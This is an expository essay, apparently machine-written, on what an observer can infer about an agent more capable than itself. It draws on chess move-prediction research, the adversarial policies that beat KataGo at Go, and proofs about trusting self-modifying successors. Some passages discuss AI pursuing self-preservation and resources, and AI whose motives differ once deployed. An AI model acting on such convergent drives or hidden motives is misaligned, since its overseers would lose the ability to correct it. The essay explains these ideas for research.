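# What an observer can infer about an agent too capable to model

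## The observer's problem and three answers to it

An agent, as philosophers and AI researchers use the word, is anything whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, starts with a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, then moves on to a chess engine, which pursues checkmate by planning many moves ahead, and to human beings, who choose and revise their goals. Describing a system this way helps people predict it, whatever goes on inside. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. Someone who thinks of the bear this way can guess how it will behave as the climate changes, without knowing anything about its brain.

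The guess works only if the person making it can figure out what the goal calls for. This is easy with a bear, but when an agent plans better than the person watching it, that person may know exactly what the agent wants and still have no idea what it will do next. An amateur watching a chess grandmaster is in this position, and so are engineers testing AI systems that outperform them. In this section, the observer is the person or system that tries to form beliefs about an agent from outside, and an agent is superior if it chooses better than the observer in the domain at issue. An agent can be superior in one domain and not in others. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. The observer's problem is to determine what it can justifiably believe about a superior agent.

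### What the observer cannot do

An observer who cannot model an agent can neither simulate its reasoning nor derive its choices from a theory of how it works. Arbital, an online encyclopedia about making advanced AI safe, has a term for such agents. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an agent is "uncontainable" if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Usually this happens because the agent is smarter than they are, but the two things can come apart. A fairly incompetent program may still surprise everyone by searching among options that people find hard to think about. And a perfect player of tic-tac-toe holds no surprises at all, since a human who knows the basic strategies can also play perfectly and force a draw. (This assumes that the program can only place noughts and crosses. If it could also pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would be playing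 a much richer game.)

In a stronger kind of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer does not have. Arbital's example is a sketch of an air conditioner, shown to someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. That person would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but would not recognise the sketch as a solution.

More effort or a better theory could not entirely close the gap, according to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), an introduction to a mathematical theory of learning. A reasoner cannot hold a complete hypothesis about something that takes more computation than the reasoner itself. Suppose an agent named Omega can model a person named Bob in full detail. Bob cannot model Omega in the same detail, because his model of Omega would have to include a complete model of Bob himself.

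How much this matters is less clear. A reader's comment under the post describes a box that takes in a network of points and links and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for big networks. But an observer can tell which one the box computes with a single test, by putting in a network of *n* points with every possible link. The box returns *n* in the first case and 1 in the second. So an observer can sometimes find out what a process is doing without being able to do it. A reply grants the point but calls such cases rare outside contrived examples.

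An observer who cannot model the agent may still know its situation, such as the rules of the game and the position on the board. They may also have watched it before, or know who built it, why and how.

### Four things to infer

The observer might want to know the agent's next action, the result of its actions, its final goal (what it values for its own sake), or the limits of what it can do. Evidence about one of these may not help much in inferring the others.

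In *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote much of Arbital, uses Deep Blue to distinguish predicting an agent's actions from predicting their result. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win but could not foresee its moves, which fits Vinge's principle that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a rich domain. Yudkowsky also imagines people finding a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could tell that it moved energy efficiently and infer that its designers were highly intelligent. But they would have no idea what the energy was for, so they would learn almost nothing about the final goal.

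It is hard to tell what an agent cannot do when it may know things the observer does not. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to someone in the 10th century trying to work out the limits of 20th-century technology. Some limits hold for every agent, though. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow until detailed prediction fails. In its *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a ball bounces between discs with a radius of 2 cm, set 5 cm apart, and each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about its path by five. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. By then no agent, however intelligent, can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. This limit applies to prediction and not to power in general, since a clever enough agent might rebuild the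 machine.

### Degrees of belief, utilities and goals

Most of the arguments about superior agents use the language of probability, where probability measures how strongly someone believes something. A person who is 80% confident of rain has a degree of belief of 0.8. The beliefs that a person holds before some piece of evidence arrives are their prior, and the evidence then updates it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* has a coin that lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and then sees one toss land heads, should lower their belief in the 40% coin from 0.5 to

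(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4.

Someone who started out 90% sure of the 40% coin would still be about 86% sure after the same toss. Similarly, when an observer has little evidence about an agent, most of the conclusion comes from the prior.

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5 to the walker, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the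 three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. An observer who knows only the order in which an agent ranks outcomes therefore cannot always predict its choice.

The walker carries the umbrella only to stay dry, so carrying it is an instrumental goal. If the walker values staying dry for its own sake, staying dry is a final goal. An agent whose final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would want computers as a means to that goal.

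Observers also face distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which they watched or trained an agent and its current ones. Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI system that chooses treatments and has learned exactly how each one affects its patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The researchers describe two models of the world the system might have learned, which agree on everything anyone has observed but imply opposite treatments for the new patients.

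### Why ability does not reveal the goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues against assuming that a very intelligent agent would have sensible aims. Its orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human, might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. An alien produced by evolution would probably care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

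The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral truths that anyone who fully grasped them would act on, because an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp such truths. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple mind that may not have the memory for complicated goals, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how probable they are. An observer who accepts it therefore has reason not to infer an agent's goal from its ability alone, but still doesn't know which goal to expect.

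### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Bostrom does not conclude that superintelligent agents are unpredictable. He describes three ways to approach the problem, each with its own conditions.

The most direct answer relies on the designers' competence. If they can give an agent the goal they intend, and that goal remains stable, then an observer who knows the goal can predict that the agent will pursue it. Greater intelligence helps here, because it makes the agent more resourceful in pursuing the goal.

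Prediction through inheritance applies to a mind copied from a human template. Bostrom has in mind a detailed computer emulation of a particular person's brain, which might keep that person's motives even after someone enhanced its abilities. He cautions that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt those motives. Nobody makes today's AI assistants by scanning brains, but a looser version of the idea has become popular. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters, most of them human, from their initial training text. Later training, on this account, picks out and refines one of these characters, the assistant. One could then predict the assistant much as one predicts a person, by asking what sort of character would behave as it has so far. The three researchers find the model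 useful but are unsure how complete it is.

The remaining answer does not require knowing the agent's final goal. Some things, such as staying in existence or acquiring resources, help with so many goals that an intelligent agent will probably pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom thinks it predicts behavior better as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it achieve its goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea but suspects that it may predict little without information about the agent's final goals.

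None of these answers lets an observer predict the agent's next action. Bostrom notes that an observer who reasons from convergent goals may foresee that a superintelligence will seek resources but still fail to imagine how, since it might exploit physics that nobody has discovered.

### Three answers

Suppose the observer has gone as far as these routes allow and is still uncertain. One proposal is to spread probability evenly over the remaining possibilities. It appeals most to objective Bayesians. Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and learning as the kind of update shown above, and the objective ones add that a prior should be free of bias. Given a symmetrical die and no other information, they hold that one *ought* to give each face a probability of 1/6, where subjective Bayesians say only that one may. They are applying the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities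 equal probability when nothing favours one over another. When there is some evidence, a more general rule, maximum entropy, picks the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. In debates about AI, people usually apply this kind of reasoning to goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the typical argument in order to criticise it. The argument is that a superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which are compatible with human survival, so it probably has one of the others unless there is good reason to think that training favours the few. A commenter who defends this starting point argues that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless someone deliberately described the space to favour them. The even spread is attractive because an observer can apply it while knowing almost nothing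 about the agent.

Other people, many of them used to thinking about opponents, prefer to assume the worst. A cryptographer designs a code as if an eavesdropper could read every message, without believing that there usually is one, because a code that survives this will also work in easier conditions. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) warns against confusing this reason with a second, which applies when a hostile AI is searching for a hole in its overseers' defences. The overseers should then actually expect the AI to find one, however rare such holes are. A third reason comes from doubts about spreading probability evenly. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared an urn holding five white and five black balls with an urn holding ten in an unknown mixture. Indifference gives a probability of 0.5 to drawing white from either, and Keynes thought that this hid a real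 difference in what we know. Some Bayesians would therefore allow a range of probabilities for the second urn, anywhere from 0 to 1. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the example of Omega and Bob, similarly replaces the single prior with a set of priors when the environment is too complex for the reasoner to describe in full. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* pairs such uncertainty with the worst-case rule, which is to choose the option whose worst admissible result is best.

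The third proposal is to base beliefs about an agent on the process that produced it. This appeals to researchers who train and test AI models, because they can see much of that process. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever led to rewarded behaviour. If a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, training will strengthen the parts of its network that make it reach for trash. More generally, an observer should expect an AI to have the motives that cause the behaviour training selects for. A comment under *Counting arguments in AI safety* supports this proposal with an example from biology. Of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs. Someone who only counted strings would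 confidently predict no legs, and would be wrong, because natural selection does not draw strings at random.

Mallen and Shlegeris do not think that selection alone can identify an AI's motives. An AI that wants reward for its own sake can score as well in training as one that wants something else in the long run and treats reward as a means of getting it. They use a prior to choose between such candidates, drawing on considerations such as which motives are simpler and what the model absorbed from human text. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that two AIs may behave almost identically throughout training but, because their motives differ, act in radically different ways once deployed.

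## Predicting a stronger player's results without predicting its moves

These three answers are all hard to test on an agent whose goals are in dispute. Board games are a better place to start, because everyone knows a chess program is trying to win, and its past results show how well it plays. An observer can forecast the next move and the final result separately, then see which forecast was correct.

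### Why the moves are hard to predict

The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty* opens with a passage in which the science fiction author Vernor Vinge recalls that he never wrote his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story. An author can say that a character is brilliant, but has to come up with the character's brilliant plan in order to show it.

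Vinge's principle extends this point from characters to agents in general, though Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its move in every position, they could have played those moves themselves and done as well as Deep Blue. They could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves. Yampolskiy (2019) uses the same reasoning in *Unpredictability of AI* to give a short proof by contradiction. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as a system that is by definition smarter than any person.

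The argument rules out only a forecaster who is right every time, or at least every time it matters. Someone could predict half of Deep Blue's moves and still lose every game to it, so the argument doesn't rule out partial prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that observers can do better than chance. When a player has to recapture a queen or lose, even a beginner can predict the next move.

A reader points out in a comment on Arbital's page that a patient person could carry out Deep Blue's computations with pencil and paper and get its exact moves. This would take an absurdly long time, but it shows that the principle needs a limit on the observer's time and tools. The page implies such a limit when it says that the programmers gave up their ability to predict the moves without the help of a machine.

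The argument does not apply to simple games like tic-tac-toe, since no opponent can be better than someone who already plays perfectly. Even so, an observer may fail to predict the exact moves. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw with correct play, so a perfect player could start anywhere, and an equally perfect observer would have to guess. An unpredictable move is therefore weak evidence that the player is smarter.

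Deep Blue's programmers had to decide whether to rely on a program whose moves they could not predict. Reasoning about whether to trust such an agent is called Vingean reflection, and it is harder when the agent is one's own successor.

### Same forecasts, different results

As a chess program improves, people become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) asks what it could mean for a weak player to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player would guess the same move for both men in any position, because a weak player can only look for a good move. The belief still has content, because someone who holds it thinks Kasparov is more likely to win, and a draw or a loss would count against it.

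In *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines a chess program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 and the observer has no idea which Deep Blue will choose, each gets 5%. Exactly one of the 20 will happen, so moves given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, which makes the forecasts well calibrated. RandomBlue then picks its own move at random, using the observer's probabilities.

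In every position, the observer makes the same forecast for RandomBlue's move as for Deep Blue's, but should expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. Suppose that ten of the 20 moves in each position are sound, the other ten lose the game, and the observer can't tell which are which. The observer then gives each move a probability of 5%, whichever program is playing. Deep Blue can tell which moves are sound and always plays one of them. RandomBlue has only a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about 1 in 1,000, of getting through ten turns without a losing move.

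This is possible only because the observer is not logically omniscient, meaning that they do not know everything that follows from what they know. Under the rules of probability, the chance of a complete game is the chance of the first move times the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Deep Blue's chance of winning is the sum of the chances of all the games it wins. If the observer's move forecasts for two programs agree in every position, and their opponent plays the same way against both, those forecasts must also give both programs the same chance of winning. A logically omniscient observer would avoid the conflict by working out which ten moves were sound and giving Deep Blue no chance of playing the others.

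A real observer cannot do the sum, because there are far too many possible games. Their belief about the result comes instead from knowing that whatever picks Deep Blue's moves is good at picking them. Strictly speaking, the observer's beliefs contradict each other, and the 5% forecasts are the ones to distrust, because they reflect what the observer can see on the board but leave out what the observer knows about the player. The conflict shrinks as the observer gets better at forecasting, and with a perfect forecast RandomBlue would play the same moves as Deep Blue.

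Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* found this unremarkable. One commenter observed that a pinball's path is also hopeless to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the two predictions require different knowledge. Someone who knew the odds of each bounce going left or right could work out that the ball would reach the bottom, but an observer who knew the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would also need to know that he is trying to win.

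A third commenter compared Kasparov to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. The result is predictable because the system adjusts its actions to produce it. This seems right, and it makes Vingean uncertainty somewhat less mysterious. It also shows that the observer needs evidence that the system can produce the result, which in Kasparov's case is his record.

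### Is a surprising move good news for the player?

*Vingean uncertainty* also claims that an observer should respond differently to unlikely moves by RandomBlue and Deep Blue. If RandomBlue plays a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, and the observer should expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue does, it has probably found something the observer missed, and the observer should expect to do worse than before. Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates that move above all the others, including the one the observer thought best. The observer's favourite might have been worse than it looked, but to beat every alternative, the surprising move must usually be better than the observer expected.

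A small model shows when this holds. Let the player choose between two moves, and let the observer be unsure how good each one is for the player. The value of the expected move follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and spread, or standard deviation, 1. The value of the surprising move follows an independent normal distribution with mean *m* and spread *s*. The player sees both true values and takes the better move. Write *t* for √(1 + *s*²), φ for the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ for the area to its left. Before the move, the player's expected value is

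*m* Φ(*m*/*t*) + *t* φ(*m*/*t*),

and once the player has made the surprising move, it is

*m* + (*s*²/*t*) × φ(*m*/*t*) / Φ(*m*/*t*).

| Surprising move | Chance that the player picks it | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean −1, spread 1 | 24% | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| mean −3, spread 3 | 17% | 0.29 | 1.22 |

So the claim fails in the first case and holds in the second. In both, the observer learns that the surprising move was better than it looked and the expected move was worse. With the narrow spread, the two corrections are equal. The estimate for the surprising move rises from −1 to −0.08, and the estimate for the expected move falls from 0 to −0.92. The player is mostly making the best of a position that is worse than the observer thought. With the wide spread, the estimate for the surprising move rises by 4.22 and the other falls by only 0.47, so the player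 has probably found a good move that the observer had underestimated.

The claim therefore holds only if the observer is quite unsure about the surprising move. For a mean of −1, the move becomes good news once the spread exceeds about 1.3, and for a mean of −3, once it exceeds about 1.9. A queen sacrifice would usually meet this condition, since it looks terrible to a weak player but could win by force. A dull retreat might not, and if a grandmaster plays one where the observer expected an attack, the attack probably didn't work.

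RandomBlue's choices carry no information about value, so after its surprising move the observer's estimate is −1 or −3. For a strong player who sometimes errs, the estimate falls between those for the two programs, because the surprising move may be a mistake. In the model, the player sees the true values, so such mistakes don't occur.

### How often weaker players find the stronger player's move

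Actual observers can predict moves much better than someone who gives every move a 5% chance. The best evidence comes from research on predicting human chess moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from Lichess, a free online chess site where the average rating is about 1,500 and one player in ten is above 2,000. They built nine test sets of roughly 500,000 positions, one for each rating band from 1,100 to 1,900. They left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They then measured how often various programs picked the move the human had played.

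Stockfish, the leading chess engine at the time, matched the human move between 33% and 41% of the time, depending on the players' ratings and on how many moves ahead the engine could look. These figures also show how often ordinary players found the engine's move. Players rated around 1,900 matched the strongest version in the test about 41% of the time, and players rated around 1,100 did so about five percentage points less often. They were trying to play well, not to predict Stockfish, but a weak player trying to predict it would probably also look for the best move.

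An observer who predicts the next move correctly 41% of the time knows a fair amount about that move but is very unlikely to predict all of the next ten. If the guesses were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 1 in 7,500.

The study also compared programs with one another. A version of Stockfish that looked one move ahead agreed with a version that looked 15 moves ahead in 45% of positions, and a version that looked 11 moves ahead agreed with it in 69%. This suggests that a predictor does better as it approaches the agent's strength, as one would expect from Vinge's principle. But the strongest version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, agreed with the strongest Stockfish only 47% of the time, hardly more than the one-move version did. Two very strong players can disagree about most moves, so the rate of agreement is a poor measure of the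 gap in strength.

Strength does not make a program good at predicting human moves either. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network called Maia on human games to predict what people would play, with a separate version for each band of ratings. Maia predicted almost 53% of the moves, compared with 46% for the best version of Leela. When they let Maia search ahead, which is what makes chess programs strong, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Predicting people requires knowing which mistakes they make, and knowing the best move doesn't help much with that.

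A model trained only on weaker players can still match many of a stronger player's moves, though fewer than a model trained on better players. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the original Maia models on three groups of players. The model trained on players rated around 1,100 matched 51.5% of the moves of the least skilled group and 45.9% of the moves of the most skilled, whom the researchers call masters. The model trained on players rated around 1,900 matched 53.2% of the masters' moves.

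These predictors have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves on a standard test, up from a previous best of 55.9%. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compared two networks that differed only in whether they received the players' clock times as input. The clock times raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points overall, and by 2.5 points when a player had less than 5% of their time left. Under that time pressure, people made serious mistakes 11.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the network with clock times and 9.5% for the one without. An observer who ignored the time pressure would therefore have overestimated the players.

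These prediction rates are unlikely to approach 100%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that the same amateur may choose differently when the same position comes up again. Monroe and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the moves that the engine Leela chooses after a long search, estimated that the highest possible accuracy is well below 100%, because Leela's choices are partly random and some positions have several best moves. An observer would therefore fail to predict some of a superior agent's choices even if the two were equally capable.

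Among people, stronger players are often easier to predict. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on chess programs that take likely human moves into account, tests the largest Maia-3 model on players of very different levels. The model matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1,200 and 61.2% of moves by those rated 2,500 to 2,800, then fell back to 58.0% above 2,800. A predictor can learn the reasons for good moves, but there are many ways to play badly. Yampolskiy suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between predictor and agent. This may be about right for a predictor that can only go by what it would do itself, but it fits badly for one that has learned from millions of the agents' past moves.

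### What ratings predict

Results are a different matter. The Elo system, on which most chess ratings are modelled, gives each player a number and updates it after every game. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the expected score of the stronger player, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A rating gap of 200 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, close to the 75% win rate that Tang and colleagues cite, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. They also mention that some pairs of Lichess players are 2,600 points apart. At that gap, the formula gives the weaker player about one chance in three million, which is too small to check in practice by playing games.

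An observer can use the formula without understanding chess. Monroe and colleagues put a new network into Leela and played 2,000 games between the new version and an older one. The new version was more than 100 points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. Versions with such networks later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Few human spectators could have found the new version's advantage by studying the moves, but it shows up in the results because they combine thousands of small differences in judgement.

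A rating summarises past games, so it predicts new games only so far as they resemble the old ones. Predicting that the stronger player will win therefore always assumes something about the starting position. If the stronger side starts without a knight or a queen, its goal and skill are the same, but its rating from ordinary games is no longer enough to predict the winner. The observer would have to weigh the missing piece against the difference in skill, and the only reliable way to do that is to look at results from games played at the same material odds.

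### When the stronger program loses

Ratings also assume that skill fits on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should easily beat C. This assumption failed badly in Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but not to the network's internal workings, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

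A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first adversary exploited this. It tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and repeated the training. The new adversary instead lured KataGo into letting it capture a large group of stones arranged in a ring. This worked in more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, the adversary still won 72% of the time.

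Human amateurs beat the adversaries at Go. An observer who knew this, and knew that KataGo was stronger than any professional, would have been sure that KataGo would win, but the adversaries won almost every game against it.

There were decent reasons to expect that KataGo would have no easily exploited weakness. Wang and colleagues note that an idealised form of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Other researchers had argued that in real games like Go, a single scale of skill describes players more accurately as they improve. The team knew that KataGo must have some weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but thought self-play would already have found and removed the easy ones. The weakness they found was simple enough for human experts to exploit without a computer, and it also affected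 other superhuman Go programs.

Further training against the attack did not remove KataGo's underlying vulnerability. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested several defences, including a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, and this might have made it bad at recognising large rings. The researchers therefore trained the first professional-strength Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an equal opponent with the same habits may never be pushed into the positions it misjudges.

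This limits what an observer can conclude from a strong record. KataGo's record supported the prediction that it would beat opponents who played roughly as its past opponents had, but the adversary played differently. More search helped KataGo somewhat by lowering the adversary's success rate, but the adversary was still the favourite at the highest setting. A surprising move by a stronger player can also be a mistake. KataGo was blundering when it ignored the danger to its ring, though a spectator might have assumed that it had seen further than they had. An amateur who was alarmed by the danger would have judged the position more accurately.

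### From games to other agents

In all these cases, the observer knows from the rules of the game what the agent is trying to achieve. Nobody had to infer from Deep Blue's moves that it was trying to achieve checkmate, and inferring an unknown goal from behaviour is much harder. An observer who is confident in a superior agent's ability but doesn't know its goal can predict little more than that it will probably achieve that goal. The rules also list every available action. The adversary found a startling way to win at Go, but it used only the moves the rules allow, which are placing stones and passing. No such list exists for an agent acting in the world, so an observer cannot be sure of having thought of all its options.

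Finally, games let people measure skill before anything depends on it. Leela could lose hundreds of test games without harming anyone, and the researchers could replay KataGo's defeats until they understood them. Someone dealing with a new kind of agent, or a familiar one in a new situation, may have no comparable record of its results.

*Belief in Intelligence* gives an example from outside games, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of reaching the airport. That confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the streets. A passenger in a stranger's car might see the same turns and have no idea where the car was going.

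## Proofs about trusting a successor one cannot predict

The passenger cannot inspect a stranger's mind, but someone who builds an agent can read its design line by line, and so can an AI system that writes its own successor. If the new agent is smarter than its builder, the builder cannot work out everything it will do, but may be able to prove something that holds for all of its possible actions. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection, and it puts an observer in about the best position they can hope for.

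According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves but came to trust the program by thinking about how it searched through possible games. An AI system that wanted to replace itself would need similar grounds for trusting its replacement. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of AI safety, treats this situation as likely. People may never design a superintelligence directly, and may instead build a less capable system that improves itself. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system judges its own improvements. Existing methods for checking software could show that a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement. An AI general running a whole war would be much harder to check, because it would have to invent strategies that nobody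 had listed.

### Reasoning about every action at once

According to the agenda, Vinge's principle rules out the obvious way to judge a successor smarter than its parent, which is to work out what it would do in each situation and check whether that is good. Game theorists call this method backward induction, because it starts from the last decision and works back to the present one. Fallenstein and Soares, in a technical report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), find the same fault in the usual model of a rational agent as an expected utility maximiser. To compare two actions today, such an agent has to know what each will lead to, including its own later choices.

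A parent that respects Vinge's principle can mention the successor's actions only inside a quantifier, a phrase like "for every" or "there is". It has to prove "for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then *a* is safe" without knowing which actions the successor will take, so it cannot start from "the successor will do *a*, and *a* is safe". Arbital applies the same rule to what the successor will perceive and its internal state.

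A general claim about an agent whose actions cannot be predicted has to rest on some fact about the agent's design. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, which might be to do nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester can propose a different action if it also supplies a formal proof that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. Anyone who believes that valid proofs have true conclusions can see that the agent's choice will always have at least as high an expected utility as the default, even if they cannot predict what the suggester will propose.

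The agent's designers find that argument convincing, but a problem arises when the agent tries to use it to approve a successor built the same way.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let *T* be the formal theory in which both the parent and the successor write their proofs. It could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. Write □φ for "the statement φ has a proof in *T*". By reading the successor's code, the parent can establish that

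(1) for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then □(*a* is safe).

What it wants to know is that

(2) for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then *a* is safe.

To get from (1) to (2), it needs a link:

(3) for every action *a*, if □(*a* is safe), then *a* is safe.

The link looks harmless, since the parent already acts on proofs in *T* itself. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory of this kind can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves",

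if *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

So if the parent could prove (3) in *T*, it could also prove "*a* is safe" for every action, including unsafe ones. A sound theory cannot prove that an unsafe action is safe, so it cannot prove (3) either. The parent can establish (1), so it knows that the successor will act only on proofs the parent would itself accept, but it still cannot conclude that the successor will be safe.

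Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", and add "φ is false" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that φ has no proof in *T*. If *T* cannot prove φ, adding "φ is false" cannot produce a contradiction, so the enlarged theory has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since *T* contradicts "φ is false", *T* proves φ.

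Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Their paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, is about agents that approve building successors very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obstacle means that the parent cannot show such a successor to be safe by the same argument that satisfied the parent's own designers, but it does not mean that the successor would be dangerous.

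The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares show that the machine cannot approve a new version that checks proofs in the same theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) traces the difficulty to the parent having to vouch for any judgement the successor might ever make. Accepting one particular judgement by a second agent is manageable.

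### Successors that have to be weaker

The simplest repair is to let the parent reason in a stronger theory than its successor does. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and build *T*₂ from *T*₁ in the same way. An agent that reasons in *T*₇ can prove the link (3) for a successor that reasons in *T*₆, and that successor can do the same for one that reasons in *T*₅. After seven rewrites, the agent is down to *T*₀ and cannot approve another. Starting from *T*₁₀₀₀ only delays this limit, and even a small bug fix uses up a level.

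Fallenstein found a way to continue forever, using an endless sequence of true theories in which each proves the next consistent. Consistency is weaker than full trustworthiness, but it is enough for some claims, such as "at every time *t*, the AI has not yet destroyed the world", provided a computer could check the claim for any given *t*. If the claim were false, it would fail at some particular time, and the theory could prove this by a routine calculation. A consistent theory cannot prove both a claim and its failure, so any claim of this form that it proves is true.

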